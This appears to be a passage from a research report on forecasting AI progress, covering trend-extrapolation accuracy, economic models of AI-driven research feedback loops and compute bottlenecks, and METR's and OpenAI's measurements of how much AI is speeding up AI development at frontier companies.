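Inside the brackets, *h* comes from the accumulating shocks and *h²/m* comes from error in estimating the drift, which compounds each year but shrinks with more data. With 33 years of data, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is about 3.7 times the yearly noise at ten years and 5.9 times at twenty. With only five years, it is about 7.7 times at ten years and 14 times at twenty.

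Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each based on the five most recent changes at that date, and compared them with what happened up to 20 years later. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. Adjusting for this gave a close fit.

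They found no significant bias for horizons of up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied. They had also dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, that showed no significant improvement over the whole period. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop, so the test probably leaves out some cases where a promising trend stopped.

The method depends on the drift staying the same. If it changes by some amount on the day of the forecast, the error grows by that amount every year, and extra data from before the change can't reduce it. Farmer and Lafond's own figures for solar modules, a fall of about 10% a year with yearly noise of 15%, show how hard this can be to notice. If the fall doubled to 20% a year, the price would be about a seventh of the forecast after 20 years and still inside the forecast's 95% range. Now suppose that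 the yearly fall itself grew by five points each year, as it might if better technology sped up the research. The price would leave the range in about the seventh year, and by the tenth it would be about a sixteenth of the forecast. (All these rates are in logarithms.)

Past breaks in trend contribute to the measured errors, but Farmer and Lafond found them neither large nor common enough to ruin the forecasts. This is reassuring about breaks like those technologies have already had. It can't show how well the method would work if a shared cause changed the pace of many technologies at once.

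Forecasts that tie progress to effort instead of the calendar have been only slightly more accurate. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared several forecasting rules on 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production has usually grown exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size.

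If AI suddenly multiplied the effort going into a technology, the rule based on effort would predict faster progress, while the rule based on the calendar would predict no change in pace. History gives only slight grounds for preferring the effort-based rule, because effort has rarely departed from its own trend.

### Is there a general bias?

Solar power is the best-known case outside AI of forecasters underestimating a technology. Farmer and Lafond put the price of a solar module at about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. For years the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed yearly solar installations levelling off, but installations kept rising. Forecasters were too optimistic about nuclear power in the United States, underestimating its cost by a factor of about three for several decades.

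Fusion and driverless cars have also taken longer than forecast. ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, was once due to start up in 2016, but its 2024 schedule has research operations beginning in 2034. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, which did not happen. AI has a history of premature forecasts too. Good gave 1978 as the date for an ultraintelligent machine, and Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

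People remember these cases because the errors were large, so counting them would prove little. The systematic records are more useful, and they don't show that forecasters generally underestimate technology. Trend forecasts were roughly unbiased, the Japanese panels were too optimistic even after allowing for the skew in their lists, and participants in the 2022 tournament were too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about climate technology in the same few months.

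The bias doesn't seem limited to AI benchmarks, since it also appears in forecasts of solar power and AI companies' revenue. A more important factor may be that makers of solar modules and AI models can quickly produce a new version, measure whether it is better and sell it without rebuilding much around it. A reactor or a railway takes years to build, so its builders learn slowly from each attempt. This explanation fits the cases, but it was developed after them, and a few of them could easily have gone differently.

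Other questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts put it at 9%.

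## Economic models of AI improving AI

If AI speeds up AI research, progress could depart from the trends that forecasters extend. Economists have derived a simple condition for how strong this feedback loop must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without extra people or chips, but AI companies publish few of the numbers needed to check whether it holds.

### Why research normally slows down

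Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI research, it is

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research effort (originally the number of researchers), and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is usually 1 or less because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. β is above zero if ideas get harder to find.

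Suppose λ and β are both 1. After efficiency doubles, the field needs twice as many researchers to keep improving by the same percentage each year. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate halves.

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists found this kind of slowdown in many fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they calculated that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms found similar results. Better algorithms do not make the next ones easy enough to find for progress to accelerate with a fixed number of researchers. For progress to accelerate, AI would have to add to the research effort.

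The evidence leaves some doubt about the equation. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that Bloom's findings also fit a rival theory, in which research on each product gets harder but firms keep moving to new products that are easier to improve. If new AI methods similarly open up as old ones are exhausted, a slowdown in one line of work is weaker evidence of a slowdown across the whole field.

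### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

To add AI to the equation, Cunningham and colleagues follow a gain in efficiency around the loop. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model from the same chips. The better model adds to research effort, which also includes human researchers and computing power for experiments, and the extra effort makes the algorithms more efficient again. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the others stay fixed. Progress keeps accelerating by itself if

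r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The parameter r measures the returns to research effort. It is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so if both grow by 10%, r is 1. When progress is steady, r equals λ/β in Jones's equation, where λ measures the benefit of extra researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

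Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, researcher numbers and computing power for experiments have all roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute. This means that tripling efficiency adds about seven ECI points. They had almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they worked out what the response would have to be:

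1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1

One more ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To roughly estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, slightly more than half of what the condition requires.

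A loop of that strength could still outpace many forecasts without any self-sustaining acceleration. At 9% a point, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If the response stayed at 9%, the loop would eventually more than double the pace of software progress for as long as companies kept adding staff and chips. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is consistent with a loop at least this strong.

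### How much of the calibration is guesswork

The fourfold gain comes from the staff's own estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. The staff were also rating Claude Mythos Preview, which is not the model used for the ECI comparison.

Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the gain in research effort. The fourfold figure is a labour uplift, meaning that researchers without AI would have to work four times as fast to match their output with it. Research also needs chips, and the supply of chips does not grow when researchers work faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% for each ECI point.

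But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably increasing. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

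The value of r is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but a 2026 estimate that also covers improvements made after initial training is tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, the higher estimate would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%.

On the other hand, research effort may be growing faster than they assumed. They left out the computing power that companies use to run AI researchers, because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing much faster than efficiency, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

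With plausible inputs, the loop could be well below the threshold or already past it. Companies could narrow this range considerably by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems.

### What r implies after full automation

The condition is simpler if AI does all the research. More efficient models let the same chips run proportionally more automated researchers, so research effort grows at the same rate as efficiency, and the two responses in the condition multiply to 1. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady pace if r equals 1, and slows if r is below 1.

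In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% ranges of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. On these estimates, acceleration is more likely than not, but only one of the three ranges rules out a slowdown. The estimates are not directly comparable with the value of 1 in the earlier calibration, because Ho and Whitfill counted only researchers as research effort, while the earlier calibration also counts computing power.

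To calculate how fast progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues averaged the estimates for the three areas, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assumed that the first doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

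A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, when duplicated work should normally make output less than double. The table shows the same equation's results with λ set to 1.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | Never |
| 1.0 | The same | Never |
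| 1.2 | 11% shorter | About 3 years |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | Just under 2 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | About 14 months |

The change in λ adds only a few months when r is at its average of about 1.4. The uncertainty in r matters far more, because the ranges Ho and Whitfill found include the value of r in every row.

All these figures assume that only diminishing returns slow the research and that algorithms have plenty of room for improvement. Nine doublings would make algorithms about 500 times as efficient, not far short of the 700-fold gain that took seven years at the level of GPT-2. The equation can't hold for much longer than that, because the doublings shorten so quickly that it reaches infinite efficiency less than two months after the tenfold mark.

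A tenfold speedup in software progress would speed up overall AI progress by less than that. The simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from additional computing power. On that assumption, if software improved ten times as fast on a fixed stock of chips, overall progress would be about five times as fast as today. The calculation by Chan and colleagues could be too cautious in another respect, because it starts from today's pace, and replacing thousands of human researchers with the equivalent of millions might speed up progress immediately.

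Better estimates of r will be hard to get from historical data. Computing power and algorithms improved together, so some gains attributed to better algorithms may have needed the extra chips. In that case, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who published papers, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. They describe the data and assumptions behind the debate as "shakier than most people realize" and recommend experiments.

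### What could slow the loop down

Diminishing returns could be worse for automated researchers than the historical record suggests. METR measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model as they spent more money. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results came from a single run, but they suggest that adding more copies of the same AI researcher may soon stop helping.

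#### Computing power

The need for experiments is probably the most disputed limit on how fast AI can improve AI. A million automated researchers would achieve a lot with today's chips if thinking harder about each experiment let them run fewer, but most of them would be waiting for chips if every promising idea needed a large test.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a parameter, ρ. Below zero, a shortage of one input limits the result however much there is of the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case in which ρ is −0.2. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. With both inputs weighted equally, the maximum speed-up is

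2^(−1/ρ)

which is 32 when ρ is −0.2, 4 when it is −0.5 and 2 when it is −1. A 30-fold speed-up would squeeze a year of software progress into less than two weeks, so a bottleneck of that kind would still allow an intelligence explosion. A twofold limit would not.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips to try to measure how well each can replace the other. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this bottleneck, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but also allow a more powerful final model, which then needs larger experiments to match.

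If small experiments are informative enough, the limit is much weaker. Researchers can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, though some ideas may work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The final training run could also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithmic efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If better algorithms help mainly when companies also use more chips, progress with a fixed number of chips would eventually stall, even with excellent automated researchers. But companies may have favoured methods that suit large training runs because they expected to keep buying chips. If the supply stopped growing, they would have good reason to look for methods that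 work on a smaller scale.

#### Data

AI models have learned largely from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can also learn from their own attempts if the results can be checked quickly. Data is therefore less of a problem for AI research than for, say, biology, because an automated researcher can change a training method and measure whether it works better.

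Data might still limit how much AI can improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues discuss AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering out bad text may give only a one-time boost, but AI systems could help build new training exercises for as long as someone can check the answers.

#### Tasks that AI can't do

A few tasks that still need people can limit the speed of the whole process. Suppose the steps of a research project have to happen in sequence, and AI does 90% of the work instantly. The other 10% takes as long as before, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. If AI does 99% of the work, the limit is a hundred times as fast.

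In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) finds that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A company could therefore see large gains in coding but little effect on the pace of research if choosing what to test still takes as long as before. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

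#### Training time

Even if AI does all the work, each round of AI improving AI takes time. Chan and colleagues think the months-long training runs are probably the most important delay, though more efficient training could shorten them.

Ord shows that this delay, which he calls the generation time, determines whether capability can become infinite in a finite time, as it does in many of the models. If each generation takes at least three months, a system that becomes ten times more capable every generation would be at most 10,000 times more capable after a year, and its capability would remain finite at any later date. Standard equations leave out the delay because they treat improvement as continuous.

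The standard equations also make infinite growth look more likely than it is. If the rate of improvement is proportional to a power of A, any power above 1 makes A reach infinity in a finite time. Ord gives other equations, such as one where the rate of improvement is A × log A, in which growth is faster than exponential but A always stays finite. The distinction matters less to forecasters, since even this finite growth would far exceed an exponential trend.

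### Temporary growth spurts

Acceleration can also be temporary. AI systems will probably be much better at improving some parts of model development than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show why this could produce a growth spurt.

Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps, each using 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If automated researchers make that step ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. If they make it a hundred times as efficient, the total falls to 50.5. Overall efficiency has then almost doubled, but further work on the same step can save at most another 0.5 units. Progress will speed up again only if AI learns to improve the other step.

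A spurt can also end because a component reaches its limit. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already use half of its theoretical capacity, perfect programs could only double the speed of those calculations. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by factors of thousands and may have much further to go.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run more efficiently. It may help less with designing new kinds of model, where testing an idea takes more resources. Early gains could therefore come mainly from the research that least influences long-run progress.

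This complicates forecasting from the acceleration condition, because the product of the three terms could rise above 1 and then fall back. Forecasters would also need to know whether AI was improving the parts of the process that would later become bottlenecks.

### A loop through the wider economy

The models so far mostly treat the supply of chips as fixed, so they leave out the hardware and economic loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector makes research in the others more productive and higher output pays for more research.

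Two weak feedback loops can combine to cause acceleration. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of improvement by 0.5% in software and 0.6% in hardware, while a 1% improvement in hardware raises it by 0.5% in hardware and 0.6% in software. Neither field can accelerate alone. But if both improve by 1%, the rate of improvement in each rises by 1.1%, so both accelerate. With more sectors, economists put these responses in a matrix and calculate its largest eigenvalue, which measures the strength of feedback across the whole network.

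The model's automation thresholds are surprisingly low. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for a general audience by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that growth becomes explosive if AI takes over 13% of tasks in every sector. At 8%, the steady rate of economic growth doubles. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in final goods production, because hardware research has suffered much less from diminishing returns. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, output goes to infinity within six years.

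The main objection is that the 13% and six-year figures leave out bottlenecks. The formula for combining tasks assumes that growing amounts of AI work can make up for a shortage of human work. Suppose a company can produce unlimited drug designs but has only enough staff to run ten trials. Under the formula, each 1% increase in designs raises output by the same percentage, but in reality additional designs would soon be worth very little without more trials.

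Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call this effect "endogenous dampening". As the number of AI workers grows, each further increase adds less, because tasks that only people can do slow down the rest. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but argue that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. This is reasonable in theory, but it makes the forecast depend on the future speed of automation, about which there is very little evidence.

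The economic loop also has practical limits. Investment in chips cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely, and data centres need land, power and local consent. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

Davidson and colleagues find that, in the model, the growth explosion could still take many decades after the economy passes the threshold if the feedback is only slightly stronger than diminishing returns.

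## Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies hold most of the figures needed for these models, and outsiders saw some of them in autumn 2026. Capabilities at Anthropic seem to be improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and AI is probably the main reason. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the speed-up will keep growing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw scores for unreleased models but, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), neither asked for nor received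 access to the models themselves.

The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an earlier version of this estimate, without the newest unreleased models, was about 1.7. Results from public models alone could still be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the underlying rate. The newer internal models are also above the old trend, which makes a lasting change more likely.

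The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR assumed different distributions of test question difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

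Benchmark tuning could also exaggerate the acceleration. A company that trains its models on tasks resembling the tests can raise their test scores more than their general ability. But a constant amount of tuning would not make scores rise faster, so this explanation requires Anthropic to have tuned its models more heavily after October 2025. Ordinary progress after that date could also look fast if progress before it was unusually slow.

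METR's staff also had other evidence, most of it now redacted. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks (those with clear instructions and gradable results). They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. How far the gains extend to open-ended work is unclear.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed with one another. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

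Even the experts closest to the subject had mostly expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. The top of that range is just about compatible with METR's evidence, but METR's central estimate is well above it.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

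Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe. Readers therefore cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. They also cannot use the assessment to improve estimates of r, the returns to research effort, because that would require knowing how fast the algorithms improved. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This may be METR's most important finding for forecasters, but they have to take it largely on trust.

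Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

An episode from August suggests why outside access is useful even with heavy redactions. In its public risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though still less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models could plausibly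 have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible but would have given most readers the wrong impression.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the researchers' speed, because their work is only one input to progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. She estimates that the labour uplift is now about 10, and she reaches that figure in three steps.

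The first separates algorithms from chips. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the savings from better algorithms. If each has supplied half of past progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

If algorithms have supplied two-thirds of past progress, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's own range is about 2.5–3, which she widens to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

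The second step separates researchers from their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

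The final step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks several months of this could have raised the required uplift to about 10, with a lot of uncertainty either way.

The result depends heavily on METR's estimate of the pace. The table repeats the first two steps for several values of the pace, assuming algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of past progress.

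| Pace of progress compared with before | Speed-up needed in algorithms | Labour uplift needed, before ideas get harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 | 6 to 9 |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

The required uplift also depends on the equal weighting. If labour's weight is one-third rather than one-half, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes an uplift of about 16 instead of 6.

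The third step is the least certain. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast for six months, Anthropic will have made fifteen months of ordinary progress, nine more than usual. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, research effort triples for each year of ordinary progress, so the extra nine months would take about 2.3 times the effort. If all of that effort had to come from labour, the required uplift would rise about fivefold, to more than 30. A figure as low as 10 could be right only if ideas get harder to find much more slowly than this calibration implies, or if the AI-driven speed-up is very recent.

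Other estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace vary widely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed about fivefold, and thought that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implied about eightfold. Anthropic had put it at roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt was very sceptical of that figure. If Anthropic was right, even a tenfold uplift could not alone explain a doubled pace.

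### Do staff reports and code counts support it?

Anthropic's employees gave a figure close to Cotra's. In informal Slack polls, where they voted by emoji, they estimated on average that in October the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People may think of the tasks where AI helped most and forget the meetings and waiting that took as long as before.

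Formal surveys have also had problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research, because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the average contributor merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. The multiple was 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. Merged code has passed the company's checks and joined its shared codebase, so the count leaves out abandoned drafts.

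An eightfold increase in code can correspond to a much smaller increase in research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps with nothing else, and coding and other work combine as labour and chips do in Cotra's second step. The uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8. AI systems also tend to write longer code. If they use 1.8 times as many lines for the same result, coding output rises about 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2.1.

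Applying Cotra's first two steps in reverse to an uplift of 2.1 to 2.8 gives a pace of progress about 1.2 to 1.5 times the old one. That is lower than METR's central estimate, but the two figures may not conflict. The code count is for an earlier quarter, when models were weaker, and the calculation leaves out any help with planning, analysis or writing. On the other hand, some of the extra code may be worth very little, because people write tools and tests they would not have bothered with before code became easier to produce.

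The number of experiments measures research more directly, but it has the same weakness. Researchers who could run only one experiment a week presumably chose the one they thought most promising. If they can now run ten, the other nine are probably less promising on average, so discoveries should increase less than tenfold. The count would understate the gain only if researchers had been bad at predicting which experiments would succeed, which is possible in a field that relies so much on trial and error.

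Anthropic has also started to publish a more direct measure of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks this share alongside how well people oversee AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) and how the company allocates its computing power. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated the share of work done by AI and found that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. But the tasks AI doesn't yet do can still limit the pace of research, so this kind of extrapolation is better evidence about how much of the work will be automated than about how fast research will go.

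### OpenAI's figures

Figures are also available for a second company, OpenAI, though it collected them itself. In September 2026, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

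OpenAI's research organisation was by then running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. But Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that the figure measures how long the agents ran, in units of eight hours. An agent that spends a day on a failed experiment counts as much as one that spends a day making a discovery. The measure can fall when agents improve, because a faster agent finishes the same work in fewer hours.

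The agents also still needed a lot of help. People intervened in more than half of the agents' successful attempts at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks by themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that success rates generally rose between January and August, and that researchers gave agents more work at every stage, from writing code to analysing results, but still rarely gave them high-level planning.

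In November a second post, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, gave more detail. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. At that rate, agents would complete unaided about one in ten projects that need three such tasks, if failures are independent.

Success rates varied widely around this average. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to be especially useful for making finished models run more efficiently, because the results are easy to check. The inference result is somewhat at odds with this. Writing a faster program inside a large, complicated system is evidently hard, even though checking its speed may be easy. If inference code is important to progress,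 it could hold up the research even while agents do most of the monitoring.

Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of computing power a day on coding agents. Spending and counts of the tokens (pieces of text) that agents process show how much work a company is willing to give AI. They're weaker evidence of how much the company benefits, since managers may be paying partly to learn how to use agents or to avoid falling behind.

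OpenAI's November post, *Research acceleration* (2026), divides its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code changed, research experiments and "OpenAI ECI", the company's own version of the capabilities index. Only OpenAI ECI measures improvement in the AI itself. In September, OpenAI had warned that overall progress would probably speed up less than its measures of activity.

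### How much credit belongs to chips

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up, but training is only one use of chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the company probably also increased its computing power for experiments. If AI lets researchers prepare three times as many experiments, the company has reason to buy or reallocate chips to run them.

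Tadepalli uses an equation from Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If Anthropic increased experiment compute in proportion to the labour uplift, labour would account for 55% of the combined effect and chips for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the whole speed-up to AI and 36% to chips, leaving 20% for other causes.

This would also change Cotra's result. If labour and experiment compute both triple, algorithms improve three times as fast, so doubling the overall pace takes an uplift of only 2.5 to 3, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That moves the required uplift much closer to the 2.1 to 2.8 estimated from the code counts and much further from the 12 that employees reported.

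There is little public evidence on how many chips Anthropic added. Tadepalli's calculation assumes that computing power costs the same per unit however much the company uses, but Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or divert them from training and from serving paying customers. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic would have added fewer chips, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. For that share to reach 80%, however, the cost of an additional unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time experiment compute doubled. One of the employees METR interviewed said ideas and computing power were the only remaining bottlenecks, which fits Tadepalli's argument.

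The division of credit between AI and extra chips may not matter much for forecasting how fast AI will improve next year. AI made the additional experiments worth running, so it still caused part of the speed-up. The division matters more over several years, because a company has only so many chips it can shift from other uses. After that, further acceleration would have to come from new chips or from labour alone.

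### Earlier automation or an explosion?

Tom Davidson, one of the economists behind the 13% automation threshold, discusses METR's findings in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He treats them as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, because AI is already better at the work than he had realised and is improving faster. He considers them only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. To explain the difference, he follows the feedback loop through three stages, which closely match the terms in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

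The first is the effect of AI capability on research labour. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate rise in ECI produced a large increase in useful work. This conclusion depends on AI having caused most of the speed-up. Someone who doubts that needs another explanation for the faster progress, perhaps that AI had become easier to improve.

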